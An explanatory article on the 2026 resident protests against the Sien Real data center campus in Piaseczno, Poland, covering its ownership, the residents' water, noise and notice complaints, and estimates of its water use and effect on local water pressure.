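# The protests against the Sien Real data center in Piaseczno, Poland

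## The site, the developer and the protests of 2026

Sien Real, a company of the Polish builder Budimex and the infrastructure group Ferrovial, is developing a campus of four data center buildings on Energetyczna Street, where the town of Piaseczno meets the village of Józefosław, south of Warsaw. Both are in the municipality (gmina) of Piaseczno. Residents protested against the campus in September and October 2026. They fear for their water supply, since the campus may draw up to 286 cubic meters a day, and they expect round-the-clock noise and pollution. Site preparation began in 2026, and the work should end in 2029.

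### What a data center does

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. Its halls hold rows of racks, which are tall metal cabinets stacked with servers. The servers store files, run websites and company software, process payments, or train and run AI models. Piaseczno already has one such building. T-Mobile Poland's *Piaseczno* describes a 3,600-square-meter site there as the company's largest data center and the key one for its network. Some customers rent only space for their own servers, which is called colocation, while others rent computing power. T-Mobile's engineers supervise the site 24 hours a day, all year.

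The servers draw power day and night, because someone is always paying by card or opening a file, and operators tend to run backups and other long jobs when fewer people are online. Engineers call the electric power that the servers themselves use the IT load. It excludes cooling and losses in the wiring.

Practically all of that electricity ends up as heat. One megawatt of IT load gives off about as much heat as five hundred two-kilowatt electric heaters running constantly. Without cooling, the servers would overheat and shut down. Temperature and humidity have to stay within fairly narrow ranges. T-Mobile lists 21 degrees Celsius, give or take four, and 50 percent relative humidity, give or take ten, for its Piaseczno rooms.

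Data centers get rid of heat in two main ways, and the difference is important to the dispute over water. Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water or coolant repeatedly. The liquid picks up heat near the servers, releases it to the outside air through something like a large car radiator (often with the help of compressors, as in a refrigerator), and returns. Little of it escapes, so the system needs little fresh water once it is full. However, the fans and compressors use electricity and make noise.

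Evaporative cooling removes heat the way sweat does. Water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules per kilogram when it turns to vapor, and the vapor carries that heat away. Removing a megawatt of heat entirely by evaporation therefore uses some 35 cubic meters of water a day, which the operator has to replace. Many such systems evaporate water only in warm weather and rely on cool air for the rest of the year, so they draw the most water on the hottest days, when households also use the most.

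Developers argue that modern Polish data centers consume little water because they have closed-loop systems, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Data center projects near Warsaw raise concerns among residents* (2026). This claim is too broad, since Microsoft (2025) reports that its own Polish sites use direct evaporative cooling. Industry practice therefore doesn't show which method the Piaseczno campus will use. Oladimeji (2026), in *Data Center Planned Near Warsaw, Poland, Sparks Local Protests*, reported that Budimex's spokesman, Marcin Graczyk, promised measures to limit water use and cooling that follows modern standards. A closed loop would fit that description, but an efficient evaporative system might too.

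Servers crash if the power fails for even a fraction of a second, and a diesel generator takes longer than that to start. Data centers therefore have batteries, which carry the load for the first minutes, and diesel generators, which take over until the grid returns. T-Mobile's Piaseczno site has both in an N+1 arrangement, meaning one more unit than the load requires, so that a single breakdown does not interrupt the power. Two independent circuits feed every rack. Operators also test the generators periodically, so neighbors can hear and smell them even in a year without power cuts.

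### The campus on Energetyczna Street

Oladimeji, who writes for the data center directory Baxtel, puts the site at 45,305 square meters, or about four and a half hectares. This is the area of the plot, not the floor area of the four planned buildings. Sawka (2026), in *Napięcie w Piasecznie. Dlaczego centra danych powstają właśnie tu?*, an article for the weekly *Polityka*, compares the site to the main market square of Kraków, which measures roughly 200 meters by 200, or about four hectares. One directory identifies the land as the former site of Polkolor, a factory that made picture tubes for color televisions. Super Express' *Ludziom pod Warszawą zabraknie wody przez wielką serwerownię?* puts the site a few dozen meters from residents' windows.

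The project received planning approval in 2024. Water will come from the local network, and a 1,102-cubic-meter tank will collect rain and melted snow, which the operator can reuse or release into the sewer.

Warsaw is Poland's largest data center market. Developers are looking beyond the city limits, according to Warsaw Business Journal, because the capital's grid has little spare capacity and electricity is expensive. In the second quarter of 2026 the city had 28 facilities totaling 159 megawatts, and companies planned another 156 megawatts. (Oladimeji counts 45 facilities, but includes those around the city, which presumably explains most of the difference.) Piaseczno is within easy reach of the capital. T-Mobile lists its own building there as 20 kilometers from the center of Warsaw.

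Sien Real had not disclosed the computing capacity of the campus when Oladimeji wrote in mid-August. The project's environmental documents list 49 backup generators with a combined capacity of around 118 megawatts, which allows a rough estimate. The generators have to power the cooling as well as the servers, and some of them normally stand in reserve, so the IT load should be below 118 megawatts, perhaps well below. A closer estimate would require knowing how many generators are spares. Half of 118 megawatts, a figure chosen only for illustration, would equal more than a third of the capacity that Warsaw Business Journal reports for all of Warsaw. Whatever its exact capacity, the campus would be far larger than T-Mobile's existing data center in Piaseczno, which has a power supply of 4 megawatts.

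The operator, the company that will run the halls or rent them, is also unknown, though the evidence for this is weaker. In Wykop's *Centrum danych w Piasecznie Sien Real*, a mid-October discussion on a Polish link-sharing site, the anonymous user who opened the thread complained that neither the operator nor the intended IT load was public. The post shows that at least one person had failed to find the operator's name, but the name may still have been available.

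Many of the protesters take for granted that the campus is for AI. Kasprzak's photographs of the September protest, in *Centrum danych w Piasecznie. Mieszkańcy protestują* (2026), show two cardboard placards reading "AI won't pay your bills" and "Artificial intelligence, real exploitation". Sawka reports that the project was described as a center for e-commerce services and data processing services in the Public Information Bulletin, the website on which Polish public bodies must post their notices. This description doesn't mention AI, but it doesn't exclude it either.

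The nearest thing to evidence that the site will be used for AI comes from the consultancy Audytel (2025), which named Budimex in a presentation as one of the new companies planning "hyperscale" sites in Poland. These are very large data centers, usually built for one of the big cloud companies. Audytel expected demand for new space to come mainly from generative AI and the regional needs of Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to a lesser extent from Polish customers. It also noted that new buildings in places supply up to 140 kilowatts to a single rack, a density suited to AI hardware. All this makes it likely that a large Budimex site would do some AI work, but Audytel was describing the national market, and this campus may differ. Neither Sien Real nor a tenant has said what the halls are for, so calling the Energetyczna Street site "an AI data center" is only a reasonable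 guess.

### Who owns Sien Real

In August 2026, the trade press called Sien Real a joint venture of Budimex and Ferrovial. Oladimeji used the phrase, and it also appears in *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*. Other press accounts describe Sien Real as a company that Budimex controls. These descriptions seem to conflict. A joint venture suggests two independent partners, and under international accounting standards it requires joint control, so that neither partner can take the important decisions alone. If Budimex alone controls Sien Real, the company is not a joint venture in that sense.

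Journalists seldom use the term so strictly, though, and the conflict is much weaker because one of the two supposed partners, Ferrovial, is the parent of the other, Budimex. In a 2025 filing, Ferrovial describes Budimex as a subsidiary of its own company Ferrovial Construction International SE. It includes Budimex's information in full in the group's report, which covers companies in which Ferrovial has economic control with more than 50 percent of the share capital. Ferrovial's press release *Budimex to build the foundations for the passenger terminal*, about a contract Budimex won at Poland's new national airport, also calls Budimex the group's Polish subsidiary. Ferrovial's *BUSINESS LINES*, on the results for 2025, includes Budimex's pending contracts, worth 1,755 million euros, in the construction business.

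Budimex's own shares nevertheless trade in Warsaw, and it has owners besides Ferrovial. After a merger of two pension fund managers in January 2023, the funds of Allianz Polska held 10.53 percent of the company, according to Budimex's *2.3. Group structure, 2.3.2. Shareholding structure*.

If Budimex and Ferrovial are the only owners of Sien Real, Ferrovial has ultimate control however the shares are split, partly through its own shares and partly through Budimex. If Budimex holds the larger share, it also controls Sien Real, so both descriptions can be true. The split remains unclear. It would matter little to residents who want to know which corporate group is behind the campus, since it is Ferrovial's either way. It would matter more to Allianz's pension savers, who share in what Budimex earns from the project but not in what goes directly to Ferrovial.

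The circumstantial evidence is mixed. A Budimex spokesman answers for the project in the press, which fits Budimex control. However, Ferrovial's *Global Strategy and 2025 Performance* describes a Digital Infrastructure division, created in 2024 to invest in data centers, and a construction arm whose work includes building for the group's investment divisions. Poland is one of that arm's three main markets, along with the United States and Spain. A project in which Ferrovial invests and Budimex builds would fit this pattern well, but Ferrovial does not mention Sien Real in its account of the strategy, so it is unclear whether the Piaseczno project follows it.

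### From the tree felling to the protests

Grzegorz Rudowski, a 60-year-old neighbor who later helped organize the protests, told Sawka that the large trees on the site were cut down first. He thought the waterworks wanted to build an intake there, which reassured him for a while. Then a fence went up. People went from house to house asking what was behind it, but nobody knew until someone found the documents on the municipality's website. Sawka doesn't say when the trees were felled or the fence was built. Both probably happened before August 11, 2026, when Money.pl's *Pod Warszawą budują centrum danych. Mieszkańcy* (2026) reported that construction preparations had started.

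The story reached the English-language trade press within days. Oladimeji's article of August 14 has "protests" in its headline, but the text mentions no gathering. It describes residents' worries about water pressure in Józefosław and a petition for a review of the water network's capacity. The headline could therefore mislead anyone trying to date the first demonstration.

The first street protest with a firm date took place on Wednesday, September 16. The next day, Money.pl's *W ich sąsiedztwie zbudują centrum danych. Zorganizowali protest* (2026) reported neighbors' complaints that there had been no public consultation or information meeting. Kasprzak, who covered the protest for the left-wing magazine *Krytyka Polityczna*, used a slogan as her headline, "The voice of people, not the hum of machines". She also found that the town was divided, with some residents defending the project.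 The tabloid Super Express reported fears about noise, water and nearby houses losing value. The turnout is unclear, which makes it harder to judge how widely the neighborhood shared these fears.

In the second half of September, the dispute spread beyond one site. Super Express' *Kolejne data center pod Warszawą. Mieszkańcy nic nie wiedzieli* revealed preparations for another data center in the same municipality, including a road that would cut into residents' land. Interia Biznes' *W Polsce są plany na budowę kolejnych centrów danych* reported protests in Piaseczno and Józefosław against two projects, Sien and LF1. Judging by the timing, LF1 may well be the project with the road. From then on, it is harder to tell which protests concerned only the Sien campus.

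Local authorities faced calls for resignations from residents at a later public meeting about the campus, according to the Super Express article *„Do dymisji!” Gorąco na spotkaniu w sprawie data center pod Piasecznem*, published on September 30. The exact date of the meeting is uncertain, but it must have taken place between September 16 and the end of the month because the newspaper refers to the street protest as recent.

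Residents protested again in October, but the date, place, turnout and demands of that protest remain unclear. A Wykop discussion from the middle of that month gives some idea of what people were asking by then. Its author listed ten questions for the investor, including the total power connection, the yearly electricity consumption, and whether anyone had measured or simulated the noise at night for the houses of Józefosław. These questions are more technical than anything on the placards, but they are one person's list, and nothing connects them to the organizers of the October protest.

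In early November, opponents of large data centers, including trade unionists and environmentalists, protested outside the Polish parliament, as Super Express' *Protest przed Sejmem. Nie chcą gigantycznych serwerowni obok domów* reported. On November 14, Warsaw Business Journal mentioned the Piaseczno protests alongside those against the developer Hillwood's 126-megawatt project near Warsaw. By the end of the month, Sawka was describing the construction on Energetyczna Street as settled and the residents as angry at the authorities, who they felt had told them about it too late.

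The reports appear to disagree about when construction began. Oladimeji wrote in August that it would begin in 2027, but three days earlier Money.pl had reported in a headline that a data center was already going up, and Sawka writes that excavators arrived soon after the first rumors. The reports most likely refer to different stages of the work. Money.pl's own summary mentions preparations for building, which fits felling trees, fencing the site and moving earth. Work on the four buildings would then start in 2027 and finish in 2029. None of the reports gives this schedule, and the 2027 date may simply have been out of date by August. But if this explanation is right, the September and October protests took place after the trees had been felled and before work on the buildings had begun.

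## What residents, the developer and the municipality argue

The protesters oppose the campus for different reasons. Anna Rzewnicka, who helped organize the September protest, told Super Express that she and her neighbors oppose the location, not the technology. Other protesters carried placards against AI itself. Moving the campus to an industrial estate far from houses would meet Rzewnicka's objection, but someone who thinks AI exploits people would presumably oppose it there too.

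### Water, noise and the value of a house

Water is the residents' most concrete worry. People in Józefosław already had low water pressure in the evenings, according to Oladimeji, and an August headline in Money.pl reported their complaint about existing shortages. The waterworks told the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* that the campus could use up to 286 cubic meters a day. A housing estate of up to 3,000 people would use about as much. If the network is already strained on an ordinary evening, another large customer will probably strain it more, even if the campus has modern cooling and wastes no water. Residents also complained to Super Express that the authorities tell them to save water in summer while a server hall goes up next door.

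Some residents had expected the site to solve the water problem. In WP Finanse's *"Sprawa się rypła". Nie chcą fabryki XXI w. Awantura pod Warszawą* (2026), a man walking his dog nearby says the mayor publicly promised a station there three years ago, probably meaning a treatment or pumping station, which would have ended the supply problems. Instead, he says, the town is getting a building that will use water, make noise and pollute. Grzegorz Rudowski had at first expected something similar. Two people's recollections can't establish what the mayor promised, or whether he meant this plot. But they help explain the anger, because people who believed in the station feel they have lost it and been given a new burden in its place.

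Residents also object to the noise. Many families moved to Piaseczno and Józefosław to trade the bustle of Warsaw for quiet and a garden, Sawka writes. Cooling equipment runs at night, when a suburb has few other sounds to cover it. Rzewnicka is more worried because another company plans a second data center nearby. The combined noise might be unbearable even if residents could tolerate either site alone.

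Rzewnicka says the nearest home is about 35 meters away. Magdalena Potocka, who started the group Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno ("Stop the Piaseczno Server Farm"), gives the same figure but says it is the distance from the house to the site boundary. The fans and generators could therefore be farther away.

Opponents expect pollution as well, and a user in the Wykop discussion asked about exhaust from the backup generators. Rzewnicka also lists the campus's electricity consumption and the heat it will release into the air. Kasprzak adds the destruction of greenery, and the large trees are already gone.

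The fear that houses will lose value partly overlaps with these other fears. Buyers pay less for a house if they expect noise, exhaust or weak water pressure, so most of the loss should disappear if the campus causes none of these problems. Some of it might remain, because buyers who have read about the protests may stay away anyway. Owners who have to sell during construction can't wait to see whether prices recover. The fear is plausible, but sale prices can hardly confirm or refute it yet, because the fence went up in August 2026 and few houses on any one street change hands within a few months.

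### The complaint that nobody told them

Sawka says residents are most annoyed that they found out too late. Rzewnicka says that a fence and an information board appeared in August and that work began right afterwards. Wojciech, 62, who will live next to the campus, told Super Express that he got a leaflet from the contractor only after the work had started. Renata, 61, who lives about 300 meters away, didn't get one. She also said that people had asked the mayor for a meeting several times and that he had found no time.

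Potocka complained to WP Finanse that residents of the first row of houses on Energetyczna Street were not parties to the environmental proceedings, although their land is right beside the site. Under Polish administrative law, a party has the right to be told about a case, inspect the files and appeal. Everyone else has to come across the public notice, which in this case was published in the Public Information Bulletin. Sawka comments that the bulletin is not like a newspaper or television, where you can sit down and understand what the officials have written.

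Perhaps the residents' best point about notice is that the bulletin described the project as a center for e-commerce and data processing services. Even people who read the bulletin might not have realized that this meant four halls of servers with cooling equipment and diesel generators.

Iwona Omelańczuk, who lives in Piaseczno, says that some public consultation is required for a data center and that there was none. Residents near the second project in the municipality told Super Express that they had known nothing about it either.

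### What the protesters want

Residents' demands have grown since the summer. The August petition asked for a review of the water network's capacity. At the public meeting in late September, residents asked how much water the campus would use, what would happen to the rainwater, how loud the equipment would be and how much power the site would actually have, according to Super Express.

By November 6 the demands were national. Super Express reported that the protesters outside parliament wanted a halt to new data centers and appealed to the prime minister, Donald Tusk. The organizers had announced the protest as part of the European campaign Stop Dirty Data Centers. They called for "clear and effective" regulation to protect residents, natural resources and the environment. A halt would presumably last until such rules were in force, although some protesters may want a permanent one.

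Electricity had become a theme by then. Rzeczpospolita's *Centra danych rosną w Polsce. Inwestycje budzą protesty i pytania o przepisy* (2026) quotes a chant from the November protest, "Power for people, not for bots!", which presents households and machines as competitors for electricity. The two placards that Kasprzak photographed in Piaseczno make related objections. The one about bills suggests that the benefits of AI go to somebody else. The other uses the Polish word *wyzysk* (exploitation), which people apply mostly to employers who underpay their workers. Neither concerns the distance to the nearest house. Two placards don't show how many protesters shared these views, but they show that the September crowd included people whom no redesign of the campus would satisfy.

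One opponent, a woman from a nearby block, told WP Finanse that nobody would stop the project now and that protesting was like throwing peas at a wall. Others told Super Express that they would fight to the end. Rzewnicka's central objection, the location, is the hardest to satisfy once the developer has cleared and fenced the site. A review of the water network or a limit on night noise would remain possible much later.

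### What Sien Real and the industry answer

Budimex's spokesman, Marcin Graczyk, promises measures against water use, noise and dust, and says the cooling and backup power will meet modern standards. The promises, as Oladimeji reports them, contain no figures. It is also unclear whether "dust" includes diesel exhaust, because the Polish word *pył* can mean dust from a building site, but engineers also use it for the fine particles in exhaust. If Graczyk meant only construction dust, his only promise about the generators' exhaust is that the backup power will meet modern standards.

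At the September meeting, the developer's representatives gave a prepared presentation for about an hour while residents called for the microphone. They then abandoned the presentation and took questions, and the conversation became calmer. The developer has also published a reply to what it regards as myths about the campus, but Potocka's group told WP Finanse that the reply left them with more doubts than before.

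A defender of the project can point to the site's industrial past, if the directory that places the Polkolor picture-tube factory on this land is right. Sien Real obtained planning approval in 2024, two years before the protests, and has presumably spent money relying on it. The plans also allow for reusing rainwater. From the company's point of view, residents are asking it to abandon a lawful project because of nuisances that have not occurred and that its engineers intend to prevent.

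Besides pointing to closed-loop cooling, other developers in the industry say that a data center can disturb its neighbors less than a warehouse, Warsaw Business Journal reports. The comparison has some merit, because a busy warehouse brings trucks through the neighborhood day and night, with reversing alarms and diesel exhaust, while a finished data center needs few deliveries. But a warehouse has no large cooling plant on its roof and doesn't need 49 generators. Which one a neighbor would prefer might depend on whether they live closer to the access road or the cooling fans.

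The comparison also assumes that the alternative to a data center is a warehouse. Residents compare the campus with the trees that stood there, or the water station some of them expected. The fair comparison depends on what else the owner could legally have built on the plot.

None of this persuades people who don't trust the company. "Paper will accept anything," one resident told WP Finanse, adding that profit guides the investor. That is a little unfair, since profit can also give a company reasons to avoid fines and angry neighbors. But Graczyk's assurances, like any spokesman's promises, will matter in ten years only if an authority has turned them into enforceable conditions, especially if another company runs the halls by then.

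### Jobs, local taxes and digital sovereignty

Supporters of data centers usually claim economic benefits for the surrounding area. Microsoft says its Polish sites create jobs, stimulate local business and bring in taxes, but this is a general claim about its own sites. It remains unclear how many people the Piaseczno campus would employ and how much it would pay the municipality.

Construction will need many workers until 2029, but a running data center employs few people for its size, because technicians and guards mostly watch over machines. The property tax that the municipality would collect is easier to estimate. For business premises in 2026, Polish law caps it at about 35 zlotys per square meter of floor space. If the four buildings had 40,000 square meters of floor, a figure chosen only for illustration, the municipality could collect up to 1.4 million zlotys a year from them, or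 somewhat over 300,000 euros. Structures such as fuel tanks are taxed on their value and would add to this. The servers, which can cost far more than the halls around them, generally aren't taxed. This would be welcome but modest income for a suburban municipality with tens of thousands of inhabitants, and it would do little for the people in the nearest houses.

Supporters told WP Finanse that Poland's digital sovereignty is at stake in projects like this one. Digital sovereignty means that a country, or Europe as a whole, controls the computers and data its economy and government depend on. The argument is that if nobody builds data centers in Poland, Polish banks and hospitals will have to rent computing power from data centers that are farther away and subject to other countries' laws.

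Whether this campus would help depends largely on its tenant. Audytel expects big American cloud companies to drive demand. If one of them rented the halls, the data would stay in Poland and under EU law, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from American providers wherever they store it. Poland would gain some control over the buildings and the data, but would still depend on a foreign company for the service. A Polish or European tenant would fit the argument much better.

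Audytel notes that the Polish state is building its own National Data Processing Center, with three new facilities, for the public administration. The most sensitive government data therefore need not depend on a private campus in Piaseczno.

Even supporters of European AI disagree about how much sovereignty a data center can provide. Rzeczpospolita's *Opór wobec centrów danych. Coraz więcej Polaków mówi „nie”* (2026) asks whether the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centers for developing AI, would strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty or deepen its technological dependence. A data center in Poland that runs on American chips could do some of both. Sovereignty is a decent reason for Poland to have data centers, but a much weaker reason to put one beside the houses on Energetyczna Street, since one farther from homes would serve the country as well if it had power and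 good network connections.

### The municipality's defense

Officials told residents at the September meeting that they had followed the law and had published information in the bulletin and elsewhere. Rudowski says a deputy mayor gave him much the same answer. After the protests began, the municipality also posted a notice on its website inviting people to read the details of the project, and said it was doing so "in connection with media publications".

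This defense is stronger than it sounded in the hall, where people shouted back that the officials had failed to inform anyone. An office that handles many applications can't decide case by case which ones the neighbors will care about, so it needs a rule. Publishing every case in the same official place treats all investors and residents alike. If officials sent extra warnings about one company's project, they might also appear to be campaigning against it.

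Residents can reply that the law sets only a minimum. The municipality could have put up posters or called a meeting in 2024, when an objection could still have changed something. It did explain the project publicly, in a notice on its website, once newspapers had taken an interest.

The mayor, Daniel Putkiewicz, may also be able to argue that he had no legal ground to refuse the project. Polish officials can't refuse one merely because the neighbors dislike it. If he had no such ground, residents who blame him for letting the project through are mostly blaming the wrong person, though they could still blame him for the silence. It is unclear whether he has made this argument, or what he believes he could lawfully have refused.

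### Residents who defend the campus

Kasprzak found Piaseczno residents both for and against the project. It is unclear what its local supporters hope to gain from it. They may accept the arguments that supporters make nationally, that modern data centers are not a major nuisance and that Poland needs them.

A commenter on Wykop responded to the criticism of Sien Real by predicting that the next articles would complain about Europe's decline and the lack of investment in Poland. The site has users all over the country, so the commenter may never have been to Piaseczno, but the concern behind the joke is serious. Nearly everyone uses data centers but would rather have them somewhere else, and if every neighborhood keeps them out, the country will have none. Rzeczpospolita warned in its September article that local protests in Poland could wreck Europe's AI ambitions.

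Rzewnicka responds that 35 meters is too close, and that a country can require more distance without running out of land. She doesn't claim that every neighborhood should be able to refuse a data center.

### Where the sides part

Despite the shouting in September, the two sides agree that the campus will draw water from the public network, that its machines will run at night, and that it will have dozens of diesel generators.

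The parties disagree about how much water the network can deliver. The industry says closed-loop cooling uses little water, but this refers to consumption over a long period. Residents are concerned about hot evenings when everybody showers and waters the garden, and peak daily demand matters more than the yearly total. The weak water pressure residents experience doesn't settle the question either, because narrow pipes could cause it as easily as a water shortage, and the remedies would differ.

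The noise dispute concerns how loud the equipment will be at the nearest bedroom windows at night. The anonymous user who started the Wykop discussion claimed that the project's acoustic analysis puts the noise 0.1 decibels below the limit, and found this suspicious. Another user replied that the engineers might already have allowed for error by assuming worst-case conditions. Both could be right about how such studies work, so the argument depends on what the engineers assumed.

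The dispute over the generators is mainly about how long they would run. People who picture all 49 diesel engines running together are imagining a long power cut, while a developer who calls them backup equipment is thinking of short tests, perhaps of one engine at a time. Neighbors would learn far more from the number of hours the engines run each year, and how many run at once, than from their total capacity.

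Both sides accept that the municipality published the notice in the bulletin, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Officials say it was, because publishing there was lawful. Residents say the notice did not inform them, because almost nobody saw it and few would have understood the name it was published under. A court could decide whether the officials followed the law, but much of the anger is about whether they treated people decently, which a court could not decide.

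Finally, the parties differ over who should choose the sites. Starkowski (2025) reports in *Hiperskalowe centra danych* that residents of Reguły, another place near Warsaw where a very large campus is planned, say vague wording about data centers in local zoning plans favors investors. He wants national rules on where companies may build and on what conditions, and he expects the lack of them to become a nightmare for investors as well as residents. Interia Biznes also blames missing regulation for making the Piaseczno dispute harder to resolve. But a protester may want national rules to set a minimum distance from houses, while a developer may want them to list sites where neighbors can no longer object. The development ministry was working on the law in November, according to Rzeczpospolita, though new rules would probably come too late to undo the approvals Sien Real already holds.

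## Whether the water network can supply the campus

The waterworks gave the figure of 286 cubic meters a day to *Gazeta Wyborcza*, and Money.pl and the trade press repeated it. It is unclear how the waterworks arrived at the number. (Anyone who wants to ask should know that the press gets the company's name slightly wrong. TED's *Poland-Piaseczno* (2022), a tender notice in the EU's procurement journal, gives it as Przedsiębiorstwo Wodociągów i Kanalizacji w Piasecznie.)

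### What the figure covers

Money.pl reports that the campus "may use up to" 286 cubic meters of water a day, so the figure is probably the peak daily demand or the most the waterworks has agreed to supply, rather than an average. The peak and the agreed limit are often the same, because a developer states its peak demand when it applies for a connection, and the utility then agrees to that amount or refuses. Engineers normally calculate demand for an average day, a peak day and a peak hour for such an application. Newspapers have published only a daily figure, but the neighbors' water pressure depends mostly on demand in the peak hour.

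The daily figure probably leaves out water for fighting fires, which engineers usually state separately as a flow the hydrants must sustain for a couple of hours. A common requirement for large buildings is 20 liters per second. Two hours at that rate would use 144 cubic meters, half of the daily figure. The network or a tank on the site must be able to deliver this water, whether or not the waterworks counted it.

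Toilets, showers and kitchens can account for only a little of the 286 cubic meters. Microsoft says about 50 people typically work in each of its data center buildings, in shifts around the clock. Four buildings would have about 200 workers, who would use about 12 cubic meters a day at 60 liters each. Watering half a hectare of grass in a dry spell might take another 20. That leaves about 250 cubic meters, and cooling is by far the most likely use. Filling a closed cooling loop for the first time also takes a lot of water, but the operator does it once and can spread it over weeks.

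### How much water that is

Money.pl compared the campus's water use to that of a housing estate of about 2,000 to 3,000 people. Shared among 3,000 people, 286 cubic meters a day is about 95 liters each, close to what an average person in Poland uses at home. Shared among 2,000, it is 143 liters each, which would be high unless they water gardens. The English-language trade press reported only the 3,000 figure, which is the more accurate one.

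If the campus drew 286 cubic meters of water every day, it would use about 104,000 cubic meters a year. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the daily amount is about 12 cubic meters an hour, or 3.3 liters a second, about as much as 20 showers running day and night.

Whether the waterworks can supply this much water depends on its daily output, its spare capacity and its demand on the hottest days, none of which is clear. If it serves 80,000 people, a number chosen for illustration, and each uses 95 liters a day, the campus would add less than 4 percent to their total of about 7,600 cubic meters. A utility should be able to supply that much unless it is already at its limit.

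The campus would increase water use by a larger proportion in Józefosław alone. The village has well over ten thousand inhabitants, according to WP Finanse's *"Ledwo da się tu żyć". Planują kolejne bloki. Mieszkańcy są wkurzeni* (2026). If there are 15,000, their households use about 1,400 cubic meters a day, and the campus would add a fifth to that. So the campus could use a small share of the waterworks' total supply but still add a very large load to the pipes that serve Józefosław, depending largely on which main it connects to.

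### What the figure implies about the cooling

Using 286 cubic meters of water a day would remove about 8 megawatts of heat if all of it evaporated. But minerals build up as water evaporates, so operators have to drain some of the water and replace it. Microsoft says that water passes through its Polish cooling systems two to five times, and that whatever has not evaporated usually goes to the local sewage plant. If the campus drained half of its 286 cubic meters, the rest would remove about 4 megawatts of heat. If it drained a fifth, the rest would remove about 6.5.

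The campus will almost certainly produce far more heat than that. Oladimeji reported that its backup generators have a combined capacity of around 118 megawatts. If the servers drew half that much power, evaporation alone would use about 2,100 cubic meters of water a day, more than seven times what the waterworks expects. The campus therefore can't rely on evaporation all year and must release most of its heat into the air without using water.

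This only partly supports the industry's claim about closed-loop cooling. A campus that never evaporated water would need perhaps 30 cubic meters a day for its staff and greenery, but this one would need up to 286, so it may evaporate some water for cooling.

One explanation is that the developer plans a closed loop with some evaporation on hot days. When it is too warm for the outdoor radiators to work well, the system sprays water into the air entering them, or onto pads in front of them, which cools the air by several degrees. An engineer could truthfully call this a closed loop, although the outdoor part uses a lot of water on a hot afternoon. If the campus used its 286 cubic meters over eight hot hours, the evaporation would absorb heat at a rate of about 24 megawatts. That could be enough for a campus of several tens of megawatts, because the spray only has to supplement the radiators.

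The other explanation is that the developer reserved more water than it expects to use as a precaution, because it doesn't yet know which tenant will operate the campus. In that case actual demand might be much lower, but the tenant could also choose a cooling system that uses the whole allowance.

Even evaporative cooling doesn't necessarily use a lot of water year-round in the Polish climate. Microsoft's data halls near Warsaw, the known exception to the closed-loop claim, draw in outside air through wet material, but the company says this system uses water less than 5 percent of the time, on days when the temperature exceeds 29.4 degrees Celsius.

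If the campus followed the same pattern and drew its full 286 cubic meters a day for 5 percent of the year, about 18 days, it would use roughly 5,200 cubic meters a year. Residents who multiply the daily figure by 365 get about 104,000, which may be twenty times too high. But the campus would draw nearly all of its water in hot weather, when people in Józefosław also need the most.

### How other data centers compare

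A much larger estimate comes from Reguły, where the developer Hillwood plans a campus. Tomasz Ciechomski, who heads a residents' association there, told Starkowski that the site could take up to 14,500 cubic meters of drinking water a day from Warsaw's waterworks for cooling. That is 50 times the Piaseczno figure. He compared it to the needs of 120,000 people. (The source of such water is controversial too: in Money.pl's *Gorąco wokół gigainwestycji pod Warszawą. Chcą wyjaśnień od ratusza* (2026), a Warsaw association objects to using water from the Vistula for commercial data centers.)

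Ciechomski's estimate of 14,500 cubic meters of water a day looks too high. Oladimeji gives the capacity of Hillwood's project as 130 megawatts. Removing that much heat entirely by evaporation would take about 4,600 cubic meters a day, or about 9,200 if half of the water were discharged as wastewater. To reach 14,500, the campus would have to be considerably larger than reported or very wasteful.

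Xylem, a company that sells water technology, says that a mid-sized data center can use up to 110 million gallons of water a year (about 416,000 cubic meters), and the largest ones up to 5 million gallons a day (about 19,000 cubic meters). The Piaseczno campus would use a quarter of the mid-sized figure if it drew its maximum every day. However, Xylem's figures are upper limits, and the company has an interest in making the problem look big.

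Piotr Kowalski of the Polish Data Center Association told Starkowski that the great majority of European data centers use dry cooling, which needs no water. Starkowski also cites an estimate that data centers account for 0.01 percent of Europe's water consumption. Both statements may be true, but the Europe-wide figure doesn't measure the effect on residents who depend on one local water main.

Dry cooling is at least feasible nearby. T-Mobile lists air cooling for its data center in Piaseczno, though that site has a power supply of only 4 megawatts. The Polish state plans one of its own data centers in the neighboring municipality of Tarczyn, and a document on gov.pl, the government's website, lists glycol tanks among the equipment. Glycol is an antifreeze used in closed cooling loops that run outdoors, so the tanks suggest that the site will have such a loop. It could still use water to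 spray its radiators in summer.

Engineers compare sites of different sizes by dividing each site's water use by its servers' electricity use. Starkowski describes a proposal to limit this ratio to 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour in Poland. A campus with an IT load of 60 megawatts could draw 286 cubic meters every day and narrowly comply. If it drew that much on only 18 days a year, it would use a twentieth of what the limit allows. A yearly limit like this would encourage efficient cooling, but it would not cap how much water a campus draws on a hot evening in July.

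### Evening pressure in Józefosław

Residents told the portal Wirtualna Polska that the water pressure in the evening is too low to wash, and that it is worst between 7 and 10 p.m. They blamed rapid construction, which the municipality's infrastructure hasn't kept up with, and also complained about a lack of schools and roads.

People in Głosków, another village near Piaseczno, object to a planned estate of 41 homes because they fear becoming a second Józefosław, known for dense building and a lack of water in the taps, according to TVN Warszawa's *Deweloper chce budować osiedle w pobliżu stawów, mieszkańcy protestują*. They had no stake in the data center dispute, so their description of Józefosław is decent evidence that the water problem is real. Pressure readings would be better evidence because they would show how far the pressure falls and on which streets.

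The campus isn't running yet, so it can't have caused these problems. It could make them worse, and how much worse depends on when it draws water.

Water loses pressure through friction in a pipe, and doubling the flow roughly quadruples the loss. A network can therefore have plenty of water over a year, or even over a day, and still leave people with a trickle at 8 p.m., when demand peaks. The waterworks could solve a shortage of volume by drilling a new well or buying water from a neighbor, but that wouldn't help if the pipes are too narrow, because the extra water would have to pass through them at the same hour.

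A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that one main supplies all of Józefosław, and that 15,000 people draw 120 cubic meters an hour at the evening peak (twice their daily average) and 20 cubic meters an hour at night. Suppose also that the pumps supply water at 4 bar, and that friction reduces the pressure by 2 bar at the evening peak. One bar can lift water about ten meters.

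| Time and use by the campus | Flow in the main (cubic meters an hour) | Pressure left for homes (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m., no campus | 120 | 2.0 |
| 8 p.m., campus draws 12 an hour | 132 | 1.6 |
| 8 p.m., campus draws 36 an hour | 156 | 0.6 |
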